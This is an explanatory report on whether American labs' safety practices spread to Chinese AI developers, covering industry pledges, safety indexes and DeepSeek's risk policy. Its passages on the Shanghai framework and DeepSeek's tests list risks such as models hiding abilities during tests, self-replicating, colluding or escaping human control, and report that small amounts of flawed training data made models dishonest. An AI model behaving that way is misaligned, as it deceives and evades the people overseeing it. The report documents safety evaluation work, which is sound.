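# Whether American labs' "race to the top" on AI safety reaches Chinese companies

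## What is the "race to the top", and how is it supposed to work?

The "race to the top" is the idea that one company's visible safety effort gives its rivals a reason to match it. The phrase is most closely associated with Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists among the company's values the aim to "ignite a race to the top on safety", so that developers have to compete over whose systems are the safest. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which companies rush products out and neglect the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the two phrases together, and Fortune (2025) reported that he presents Anthropic's own safety policy as an example for other companies.

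The argument grew up among a handful of American companies that sell to many of the same customers, compete for the same researchers and face the same legislators. Several of the world's most capable models now come from China, where much less of that holds. If the push stops at the Pacific, even a complete success in California leaves a large part of the field as it was. Six Chinese developers matter most for the question:

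- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and became known worldwide in January 2025 for its reasoning model R1.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, a Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University that makes the GLM models.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, which develops the Qwen models.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai company that makes language and video models.
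- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, which runs the chatbot Doubao.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. The tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, check whether a model could help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or could escape human control. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model for harm, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs. A system card is the document a company releases with a model to report its abilities, safety tests and known risks. A shorter version is called a model card.

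Companies also differ in how they release models. A developer that releases open weights publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Staged release means giving access in steps, perhaps to chosen partners first, and widening it after safety checks. Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Amodei has compared its goal to an accurate MRI scan. This report uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of any of these practices from one company to another.

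### What Anthropic hoped its policy would do

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023 and built it from if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability level, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would adopt a stricter set of safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. The company called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would require.

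In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the RSP as version 3.0. Its announcement explained the original's "theory of change", or how a voluntary policy might change the industry (Anthropic, 2026). Making safeguards a requirement for launching a model would push Anthropic's own staff to build them quickly. Announcing the policy would also encourage other AI companies to introduce similar ones, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". The company hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other developers and governments that they needed to act too. It expected to need governments' help with some later protections, such as stopping misuse by states, because these looked too hard for any one company.

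The race-to-the-top item contains two claims. The first is that competition will give rivals an incentive to improve their safeguards, and that they will do so. The second is that the policies will later become industry standards or inform laws. A rival could be subject to such a law without feeling any competitive pressure, or the reverse.

Anthropic considered from the start how other companies might come to imitate its RSP. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the company's co-founders, one of them recalls working on the idea in late 2022 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher outside the company. They first considered a single cap on scaling models until researchers had solved certain safety problems, then moved to a series of thresholds with tests at each one. They also decided that a third party should propose the idea, because other companies would be less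 likely to adopt a competitor's proposal. Christiano designed it, and Anthropic announced its own version within a month or two of his. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) still writes that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and that it meant the RSP as an example others could draw on.

Anthropic's co-founders compare the race to the top to the seat belt, which one manufacturer develops and the rest copy. Amodei argues that others will follow if a company can show that it does well on safety while staying competitive. Another co-founder calls it self-defeating for a company to fail nobly, since that leaves the decisions to people who do not care about safety. This is why Anthropic insists on building frontier models. According to Philipp Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, being at the frontier lets the company publish its practices, hire the best researchers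 and speak with credibility on policy, and rivals who see the practices work then copy them.

### Six channels from one company to another

Amodei lists regulation, researchers' preferences and "even sometimes" customers' views as sources of this pull. Three more come from his colleagues and other Anthropic documents. The six depend on quite different relationships between the two companies.

The most obvious channel is customers comparing suppliers. If a bank tries two models and signs with the one it trusts more, the losing supplier has a financial reason to catch up. Anthropic's co-founders report that buyers dislike models that invent facts or that users can easily "jailbreak" (talk out of their safety rules), and that customers on sales calls often give safety as their reason for picking Claude. Anthropic is describing its own sales calls, so this account deserves some skepticism. Safety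 frameworks also address risks that customers don't notice. A bank is harmed directly when a model makes up a figure, but it sees no benefit from a test of whether the same model could help someone grow a pathogen. Customer pressure should therefore push harder on reliability than on catastrophic risk.

Customer pressure requires a shared market, and Anthropic has closed part of that market itself. Amodei wrote in a statement on American AI leadership that the company restricts sales of its services to Chinese-controlled companies, at some cost in revenue. A Chinese-owned manufacturer therefore cannot credibly threaten to leave Qwen for Claude, so any customer pressure that reaches Chinese developers from Anthropic has to come largely from buyers who can switch, such as a software firm in Jakarta or Berlin.

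The labour market works in a similar way. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei described how Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and a pioneer of interpretability, led the company's early research in the field for three or four years while it had no commercial use. Many recruits joined for that work. Amodei says he asked them to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down, and that interpretability teams then appeared elsewhere. He adds that Anthropic lost an advantage as a result and had to find something new that others were not doing, which is what "race" refers to in the phrase.

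For that to happen, the same candidates must hold offers from both companies, and enough of them must care about safety. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the RSP, described researchers with a different priority in July 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that if Anthropic announced it was slowing down, some competitors would be delighted and would expect it to help their own recruiting, because plenty of people want to work wherever the frontier is. So recruits reward a company for safety when it is also at the frontier. Karnofsky told his interviewer that he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not a neutral source on the company, but this point counts against its theory.

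Companies can also influence each other through reputation. Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that some companies took up interpretability because it inspired them and others because they worried about looking less responsible than their competitors. Neither motive requires a shared customer, labour pool or regulator. But reputational pressure does require a common audience, such as journalists, investors or fellow researchers, whose opinion matters to both companies. An executive in Hangzhou who answers mainly to Chinese users and officials may dislike a bad write-up in the American press and still have no reason to change anything.

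A company can also influence others by showing that a safety measure is affordable. Safety work takes money and time, and managers who think it will ruin the product can easily argue against it. Karnofsky's preferred strategy is to develop measures that reduce risk, then make them so cheap that rivals have little excuse not to adopt them. His example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make a model much harder to jailbreak. He says that getting them to work took considerable effort, and making them cheap and practical enough for others to adopt took more. Anthropic reports that it turned on its ASL-3 safeguards, which rely on similar classifiers, in May 2025 and has kept them running at reasonable cost.

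Such a proof can carry over between companies that share no market, labour pool or regulator, as long as their products are similar. A hosted service runs its classifier on its own servers, between the user and the model, but someone who downloads open weights can run the model without it. Evidence that a hosted service can filter cheaply therefore doesn't show that an open-weight developer could protect its downloads in the same way. Anthropic also doubts that its own costs will stay reasonable at higher safety levels. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

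Publishing a method for others to reuse requires the least of other companies, which only have to read the paper and have the engineers to apply it. According to Fortune, Amodei shares Anthropic's safety research openly, including interpretability and constitutional AI, a technique in which a model learns by judging its own answers against a written set of principles. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that constitutional AI and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, have spread throughout the industry. He added that, according to sceptics, these methods spread because they make models more useful, and are commercial innovations more than safety measures. If the sceptics are right, the published methods that spread most are the commercially useful ones, so a Chinese company's use of them is little evidence that it felt any pressure to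 be safe.

Law depends less than the other channels on what a rival wants. Legislators find it easier to require something that a few companies already do, and a voluntary policy gives them a working model. One Anthropic co-founder says that when he explained the RSP to senators as a set of measures that make the company's models safe and hard to steal, they thought it completely normal and were surprised that not everyone did it. Once a practice becomes law, every company under that law must follow it, so this channel requires the two companies to share a regulator, though not necessarily one in their home country. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it has its offices. A Chinese developer that sells only at home answers to Chinese authorities, who may borrow an American idea but have no duty to.

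### An example with invented numbers

The customer channel is the easiest to put into figures. Take a firm that is deciding whether to adopt a safety practice which a rival already has. Let *s* be the share of the firm's revenue that comes from customers who compare it with the safer rival, *v* the fraction of that revenue it would lose by lagging behind, and *c* the cost of the practice as a share of all its revenue. Then the firm adopts the practice if

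*s* × *v* > *c*

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that lagging would cost a firm 10% of the revenue in play (*v* = 10%) and that the practice costs 3% of its total revenue (*c* = 3%). A firm with an overlap of *s* = 50% stands to lose 5% of its total revenue by lagging, so it adopts the practice. A firm with *s* = 10% stands to lose only 1%, so it does not. The break-even overlap is *c* divided by *v*, or 30%. Below that, a rational firm would not follow its rival's example.

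| Comparing customers (*s*) | Loss from lagging (*v*) | Cost (*c*) | Revenue at risk (*s* × *v*) | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 3% | 5% | Yes |
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 1% | No |
| 10% | 10% | 0.5% | 1% | Yes |
| 10% | 40% | 3% | 4% | Yes |

The firm with little overlap would still adopt the practice, with the same customers, if someone lowered the cost to 0.5%. This is the argument for Karnofsky's cheap measures and for publishing methods. The firm would also adopt if the customers it shares cared four times as much, but that is harder to arrange because they must first be able to see the difference between the two suppliers. A practice that nobody outside the company can observe has a *v* close to zero, however valuable it is. One reason to publish system cards is that they let buyers compare suppliers.

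If a law applies to a firm, fines or exclusion from a market can make lagging expensive even when none of the firm's customers compare companies on safety. The inequality leaves out researchers and reputation, and it assumes the firm knows *v*, though companies seldom learn for certain why a customer left. It still shows that the same safety effort at Anthropic can give one company a strong reason to act and another no reason, even if the second is no more reckless than the first.

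### The record among American companies

Anthropic counts the spread of safety frameworks among its policy's successes. It writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the policy's announcement, and that some companies later introduced classifiers like its own to guard against biological weapons. Its co-founders say other companies also followed its lead on interpretability research and on the Frontier Red Team, which tests Anthropic's models for security risks. One co-founder says rivals "cloned" the team "almost immediately".

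Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the other companies all followed Anthropic's lead within a few months. The dates partly support this. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, but Google DeepMind took eight months, until May 2024, and Meta took 17.

There is outside support for the broader claim. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, reviewed the policy's history after its 2026 rewrite. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since September 2023 and write that many of them modelled theirs on Anthropic's. They also point to a new clause that commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and can match them at comparable cost.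 With this clause, Anthropic has agreed, at least on paper, to follow its competitors' example as well as set one.

Companies can also imitate a competitor that weakens its safety commitments. Williams and Freund worry that companies which strengthened their commitments after Anthropic did will now follow it in weakening them, because version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

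Anthropic probably caused some of the spread of these policies among American companies, but its own account can't establish how much. Christiano's concept was public at about the same time as the RSP, so a company that adopted thresholds and tests may have taken them from him. Governments were also asking for such policies. Meta published its framework in February 2025, just as it reached a deadline that it and other companies had accepted at a summit in Seoul the year before. Even where companies share almost all the same customers, staff and legislators, then, it is difficult to separate the effect of a rival's example from other pressures in the same direction.

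Anthropic's retrospective lists no Chinese company among either the successes or the disappointments. The disappointments are that Anthropic's capability thresholds were ambiguous, so the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed one, and that government action in the United States came slowly. An omission from a blog post is weak evidence, but Anthropic was making the case for its own influence and had every reason to mention any Chinese imitator it knew of.

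### Is pressure enough?

Steven Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, gave the main objection in the title of a post in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*: "Don't rely on a 'race to the top'". He accepts that competition can make AI products better. When a model behaves badly, customers complain, the company hurries to fix it, and its competitors hurry too. But pressure to be safer does not make every developer safe enough, so he argues that governments need to "lift up the floor" with minimum safety practices.

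The worst risks depend on the least careful company. If ten companies can build a model that helps with biological weapons and nine have excellent safeguards, a person who wants such help will go to the tenth. A race to the top raises average safety but may do nothing for the least careful company, which is likely to have the fewest customers who compare it with rivals and the least interest in its standing among safety researchers.

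Karnofsky's view of the industry makes the objection harder to dismiss. He does not think competition is the only thing stopping AI companies from slowing down. Too many of them, he told 80,000 Hours, do not believe in the risks, or may not care about them, and do not want to slow down at all. He also sees no way to bring AI risk down to a low level without government policy. Unlike the pessimists, though, he thinks partial success is valuable. If responsible companies hold most of the industry's resources, he argues, their AI systems could help detect and counter dangerous ones built by others. That is a reasonable hope for some threats, such as a misbehaving AI system that other systems can spot, but it is less reassuring for a weapon that a malicious user needs to build only once.

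The usual reply is that voluntary policies were never meant to be the last step. Anthropic points to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which start to require developers of the most advanced models to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund agree that these rules built on the companies' own frameworks. So in about two years, the race helped to create a minimum standard of the kind Adler wants.

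The laws set a low minimum so far. According to Anthropic's summary, they require a company to create and publish a framework for assessing and managing the risks. That is much weaker than requiring it to meet a particular standard of safety, and Anthropic concedes that safety has yet to gain real traction with the federal government. California, New York and the European Union can also bind a Chinese developer only so far as it does business there. For the rest of its business, the reply to Adler depends on whether Beijing writes similar rules, and an American company's good example has no obvious influence on that decision.

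### Four tests of whether a Chinese company copied

Similar practices at two companies do not show that one learned from the other. Both may have responded to the same scandal or regulator, or had the same fairly obvious idea. Four tests help tell these cases apart.

Timing is the simplest test. A practice that a Chinese company had before any American rival published it cannot be a copy, but one that appears within months of a prominent American release may be. The test is weak by itself because American companies publish something about safety almost every month, so nearly anything a Chinese developer does will come shortly after an American publication. A long delay does not rule out copying either, as Meta's 17-month delay suggests.

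Borrowed wording is better evidence, as long as it is distinctive. Any two documents on AI risk will mention cyberattacks and biological weapons. It means more if a company reproduces an unusual threshold, an unusual way of dividing up the risks, or a scale of safety levels with Anthropic's definitions, and more still if it cites the original. One can look for such matches in a document like DeepSeek's risk policy by comparing its categories with those in the American frameworks. Translation makes matches harder to identify, and a match doesn't show how the wording reached China. A phrase that began in an American policy may have arrived through an international pledge or a European code, in which case the American company had some influence, but not through competition.

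A company's stated reasons are also evidence. If executives or researchers say they adopted a practice because a rival had it, or because recruits kept asking about it, that is direct testimony about how the practice spread. But people adjust their reasons to suit their audience. A company that seeks foreign customers has reason to stress how closely it follows international practice, while one that depends on the goodwill of Chinese officials may prefer to credit a domestic rule for something its engineers learned from an American paper. An explicit acknowledgement that a company followed an American example is therefore fairly strong evidence of American influence, but the lack of one is little evidence against it.

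The hardest test is whether another cause explains the change equally well. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes its first results on biological misuse a month after an American rival does, and a week after a Chinese regulator asks for such results. The timing fits both explanations, but the behaviour of other companies would help separate them. If every developer under the same regulator published that week, including those with no foreign customers and no visible interest in American research, the regulator is the better explanation. The case for copying is much stronger if only the company with a large business abroad published, or if it reported tests that the American rival had reported but the regulator had never requested.

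## Did Chinese companies keep the safety pledges they signed?

Chinese companies mostly did not keep the promises that were specific enough to check. Three signed an international pledge to publish a safety framework, and by October 2025 none had fulfilled it. Seventeen companies signed a domestic pledge in December 2024, but its terms are so loose that it is hard to say what would count as breaking it. The French company Mistral signed the same international pledge as the three Chinese companies, and it had no published framework in mid-2026 either.

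### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by 16 companies. Nine were American, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The UK government called the agreement a world first and stressed that it included companies from China and the Middle East. The only Chinese company to sign was Zhipu, a start-up now called Z.ai.

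The easiest promise to check was that each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It has eight clauses. Each company agrees to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also agrees to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how it chose them. It must describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard is good enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The remaining clauses cover research, staff, public reporting and the role of outsiders such as governments and academics.

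The commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A company whose best model trails the leaders by some months could therefore argue that it has nothing to report yet, though that would be an odd argument from a company that chose to sign.

Other Chinese developers had the chance to join. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit. He does not think their absence necessarily meant a lack of interest, and in January 2025 he hoped more would sign in time for the Paris summit. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records new names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris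 summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, along with Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic. 01.AI, founded by the former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, develops open models. The list then had 20 companies, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance had not signed.

### The AI Industry Alliance's commitments

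By then China had its own pledge, the AI Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance. Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed it on 24 December 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and promotes AI safety in China. The Alliance is an industry body guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It works closely with the ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which drafted the commitments.

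Most of the companies relevant here signed. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax, along with Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and two state-owned telecoms groups. ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot signed neither these commitments nor the Seoul commitments.

Singer finds similar promises in the two texts, sometimes in identical language, and concludes that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese ones directly. He argues that China wrote a separate text because an idea about governance lasts longer in Chinese politics if officials can trace it to Chinese roots. For this reason, Beijing often starts a domestic project shortly before it joins an international one. For example, it launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley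 Declaration, the statement from the first AI summit in 2023.

The similarities are greatest in the general aims. The specific duties differ more:

| Subject | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | AI Industry Alliance commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming (simulated attacks) for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before a release or update, with priority for reasoning and for reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
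| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Defences against poisoned training data, controls on access to user data, penetration tests and an emergency plan |
| Transparency | A published safety framework, public reports on abilities and limits, and further detail for governments | Disclosure of safety measures, abilities, limits and risks, for example in model documentation or service agreements |
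| Responsibility | Assigned roles and enough resources to carry out the promises | A designated safety leader and a specialist team |
| Open weights | No specific duty | "Appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects |
| Thresholds | Levels of severe risk the company would find intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines |
| Halting | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risks below the threshold | No such promise |

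The Chinese commitments are more thorough than the Seoul commitments on data and infrastructure. They also address open releases, which the Seoul commitments leave out even though several of their signatories publish model weights. But a company could meet the Chinese testing clause by checking how reliably its model answers medical and legal questions, without testing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

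The Chinese pledge differs most from the Seoul commitments on thresholds. Each Chinese signatory sets its own baseline (roughly translated, one that fits actual needs). If a model exceeds it, the company should have some process for dealing with the risk, but it has not promised to delay or cancel anything, a decision that was central to the Seoul commitments. Singer suggests that the Chinese government was trying to show support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines could have looked too restrictive.

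The Chinese pledge's one advantage over its foreign model is the state's interest in it. Singer points out that in 2019 and 2020 the Alliance's working groups produced an industry pledge and recommendations that became a foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs such a pledge may reasonably expect some of it to become law.

### What the signatories did next

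CAICT soon asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how their safety teams were structured and which datasets they used for testing. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Chinese developers were therefore hearing about Anthropic's policy from a think tank under their own ministry, so the American idea could spread to them without any of them fearing the loss of customers or recruits to Anthropic.

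The results appeared in July 2025. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance by the think tank CAICT, counts 22 signatories, 18 companies that disclosed what they were doing, and 43 practices covering safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming and emergency response. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) called the disclosures "relatively generic" and found little detail on what any individual company did. CAICT proposes testing, trial environments and work with third parties as future ways to verify company disclosures. Most signatories did report back, but the public still has to trust that their reports are accurate.

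In the same month, CAICT and other members of the China AI Safety and Development Association released a revised text. The association is a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The new version, reprinted in full by the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025), has seven commitments. Companies now also promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "high-risk scenarios" and to take part in international exchanges on safety. Concordia AI notes that the text does not define those scenarios and drops the original's references to AI agents and robots. The revised text still sets no threshold at which a company would stop.

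It is unclear whether DeepSeek opted out of this revision. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) described the company as conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments. A reader commented under the article that this was misleading, because the second round was only a plan for future work and DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first. Concordia AI's account favours the reader's view, since it describes five new signatories, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, as joining the original 17 and mentions none leaving. The research network's own members also issued the revised text, so a company's absence from it may mean very little.

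Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI deserve some leniency for missing the original deadline, the Paris summit, because they signed only three days before it. But by October they had had eight more months. Z.ai had nine months before the summit and eight after it.

Elmgren and colleagues note that compliance elsewhere is also patchy. The American signatories have a much better record of publishing frameworks, but they have been backing away from the promise to halt. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and a review that July found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned theirs. A fair comparison should count that against them, although a company with a weakened framework has still published something that outsiders can criticise.

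### The Shanghai framework

Chinese researchers wrote a framework with red lines in 2025, but the commercial developers had no part in issuing it. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. It grew out of the "45-degree law", which the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had presented a year earlier. He argued that if safety and ability are the two axes of a graph, AI should advance along the diagonal, so that safety keeps pace. He also proposed yellow lines to warn of danger and red lines that models should not cross.

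The framework applies that scheme to seven areas of risk:

- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical weapons;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- strategic deception and scheming, such as a model that hides its abilities during a test;
- AI research and development that runs without human control;
- self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other machines without supervision;
- collusion, in which several AI agents work together, for example to trick people out of money.

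The framework sets a red line and earlier warning signs for each area. It also covers the steps from identifying a risk to reducing it and deciding who is responsible. It is much closer to an American safety framework than anything in the Alliance's commitments is. Concordia AI calls it China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models, but Concordia co-wrote it and so is not a neutral judge.

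In a technical report published with the framework, the laboratory also tested 18 Chinese and foreign models for signs that they had crossed the lines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests in February 2026 as version 1.5. It lists 13 models, including the American models GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight are Chinese, from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Z.ai, Tencent and Alibaba, but none is from DeepSeek.

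Version 1.5 updates five of the seven areas, all except biological and chemical weapons and collusion. For cyberattacks, the researchers built 32 simulated environments in which an AI agent had to find and exploit weaknesses on its own. In a separate set of hacking puzzles, models quickly solved the easy and medium-difficulty ones but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from their own mistakes. On deception, Liu and colleagues found that if just 1–5% of a model's training examples were flawed, it could become dishonest on unrelated subjects too. They also tested remedies, and one training method made models up to 62% less likely to shift their opinions under manipulation, by the team's own measure, without reducing their general ability.

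American and British influence is easy to find in this work. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on frontier risks. Elmgren and colleagues report that the laboratory ran tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. They also cite Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who saw the risks the laboratory studies and the methods it uses converging with American and British ones.

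None of this required a race, however. Shanghai AI Laboratory trains models, but it is a public research institute and does not compete with Anthropic for business customers. It can study a published American method because the method is useful, or because the Chinese government wants expertise in the field. Its framework is a voluntary guideline for developers. The laboratory tested models that were already available, so its findings came too late to affect their release. A year after the framework came out, three of the leading Chinese developers still had not published one of their own.

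### What the 2026 safety index found

That last finding comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. The graders included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

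The experts graded against fixed standards, not on a curve. Each covered the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the area scores to get an overall score. On its scale, an A+ is 4.3, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Home country | Overall score | Published safety framework? | Answered the survey? |
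|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | UK, US-owned | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | No | No |

The Chinese companies did better in some areas than in others. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- for current harms, which covers everyday safety and misuse, while Meta got a D-. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability evaluations. On safety frameworks, they got little credit for having signed pledges, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly higher marks because they have dedicated safety teams. According to the Future of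 Life Institute, the ratings of all three reflect China's regulations more than any leadership by the companies.

The Chinese companies also showed no sign of catching up. Z.ai and DeepSeek had lower overall grades than in the previous edition, from late 2025, and Alibaba Cloud's grade was unchanged. Two of the indicators were new, so a lower grade does not prove that a company became less careful.

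The scores of xAI and Mistral make it harder to attribute low scores to geography. xAI, Elon Musk's company, recruits from the same pool of researchers as Anthropic, sells to many of the same customers and answers to the same legislators. If visible safety work leads rivals to improve, it should have had a strong effect on xAI, yet xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. xAI has published a framework, but reviewers found that nobody at the company has clear authority to act on it and that its thresholds are in effect not binding. Mistral came last, even though it signed the Seoul commitments at the start and is based in the European Union, which has stricter AI rules than the United States.

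A low Chinese score is not enough to show that American influence fails to reach Chinese companies, because the same influence also failed to change an American company. The attitude of a company's leaders may matter as much as its market. The institute says that Mistral's executives consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, and it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

Nationality still seems to matter. The five American-owned companies average about 1.8 and the three Chinese ones about 0.7, and four of the five American-owned companies scored above every Chinese company. Nine companies, one of them European, are too few to separate the effect of country from those of size, wealth or management, but the scores are not evidence that Chinese companies are spread across the same range as the rest.

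The index's limitations probably disadvantage Chinese companies more than others. Its evidence is mainly public documents, and the institute admits that it often cannot distinguish poor safety practices from unpublished ones. A developer that reports its tests privately to a Chinese regulator would get little credit. Companies could fill some of the gaps by answering a 35-question survey, but Z.ai was the only Chinese company to do so. The others also lost credit for not taking part, because participation is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is reporting to a scheme run by the G7, which does not include China. The institute tried to compensate by briefing reviewers on Chinese law and how it affects what companies disclose.

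These problems affect the scores more than the finding about frameworks. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks, so a private one does not meet the pledge. The finding is less clear for Z.ai, because the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 edition listed the company's framework as published, with implementation in progress. At about the same time, Elmgren and colleagues reported that no Chinese signatory had met its commitments. The institute may have accepted a document that it later judged inadequate, or the earlier entry may have been a mistake. MiniMax and 01.AI were not among the nine companies, so the index cannot show whether either published a framework after October 2025.

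## Does DeepSeek's risk policy amount to a scaling policy?

DeepSeek's policy is a safety framework, but it governs the release of models more than their development. The 12-page "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary", which the company put on its website on 3 December 2026, lists the dangers DeepSeek tests for and sets conditions for publishing a model's weights. Six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found no published framework at DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments to write one.

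A scaling policy in Anthropic's original sense delays the training of stronger models until safeguards are ready, while DeepSeek's policy restricts what the company releases to the public. The difference would have seemed larger a year earlier, before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training.

Screenshots in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), show that the document was on DeepSeek's website on 3 December and gone on 4 December. Guancha reported no reason for the removal. Reporters had already read the document and users had saved copies, so its main provisions are known, though mostly through the press.

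### What DeepSeek tests for

DeepSeek uses "systemic risk" and "frontier risk" as names for the same thing, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a notice in the National Business Daily. Both refer to the danger that the most advanced general-purpose models could have consequences for society as a whole. The policy covers four areas:

- **Cyberattacks:** whether a model could carry out large-scale attacks.
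- **Chemical and biological risks:** whether it makes such weapons easier to design, obtain or use.
- **Harmful manipulation:** whether it could persuade or deceive large populations, or sway powerful decision-makers.
- **Loss of control:** whether people could lose the ability to steer, modify or shut down the model.

In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article in the business news outlet Yicai, uses deception to illustrate the difference between ability and tendency. A model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so poses a different risk from one that is also inclined to deceive. The distinction is more useful for a hosted model than for open weights, because someone who downloads a model can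 retrain it and change its inclinations.

The evaluators then combine the test results with an account of how harm might occur. They record how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain they are and why, and how much the new model adds both to existing risk and to risk that builds up over many releases. This list comes from the fullest press account of the document, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, written by 程 (2026) for the technology site Zhidongxi.

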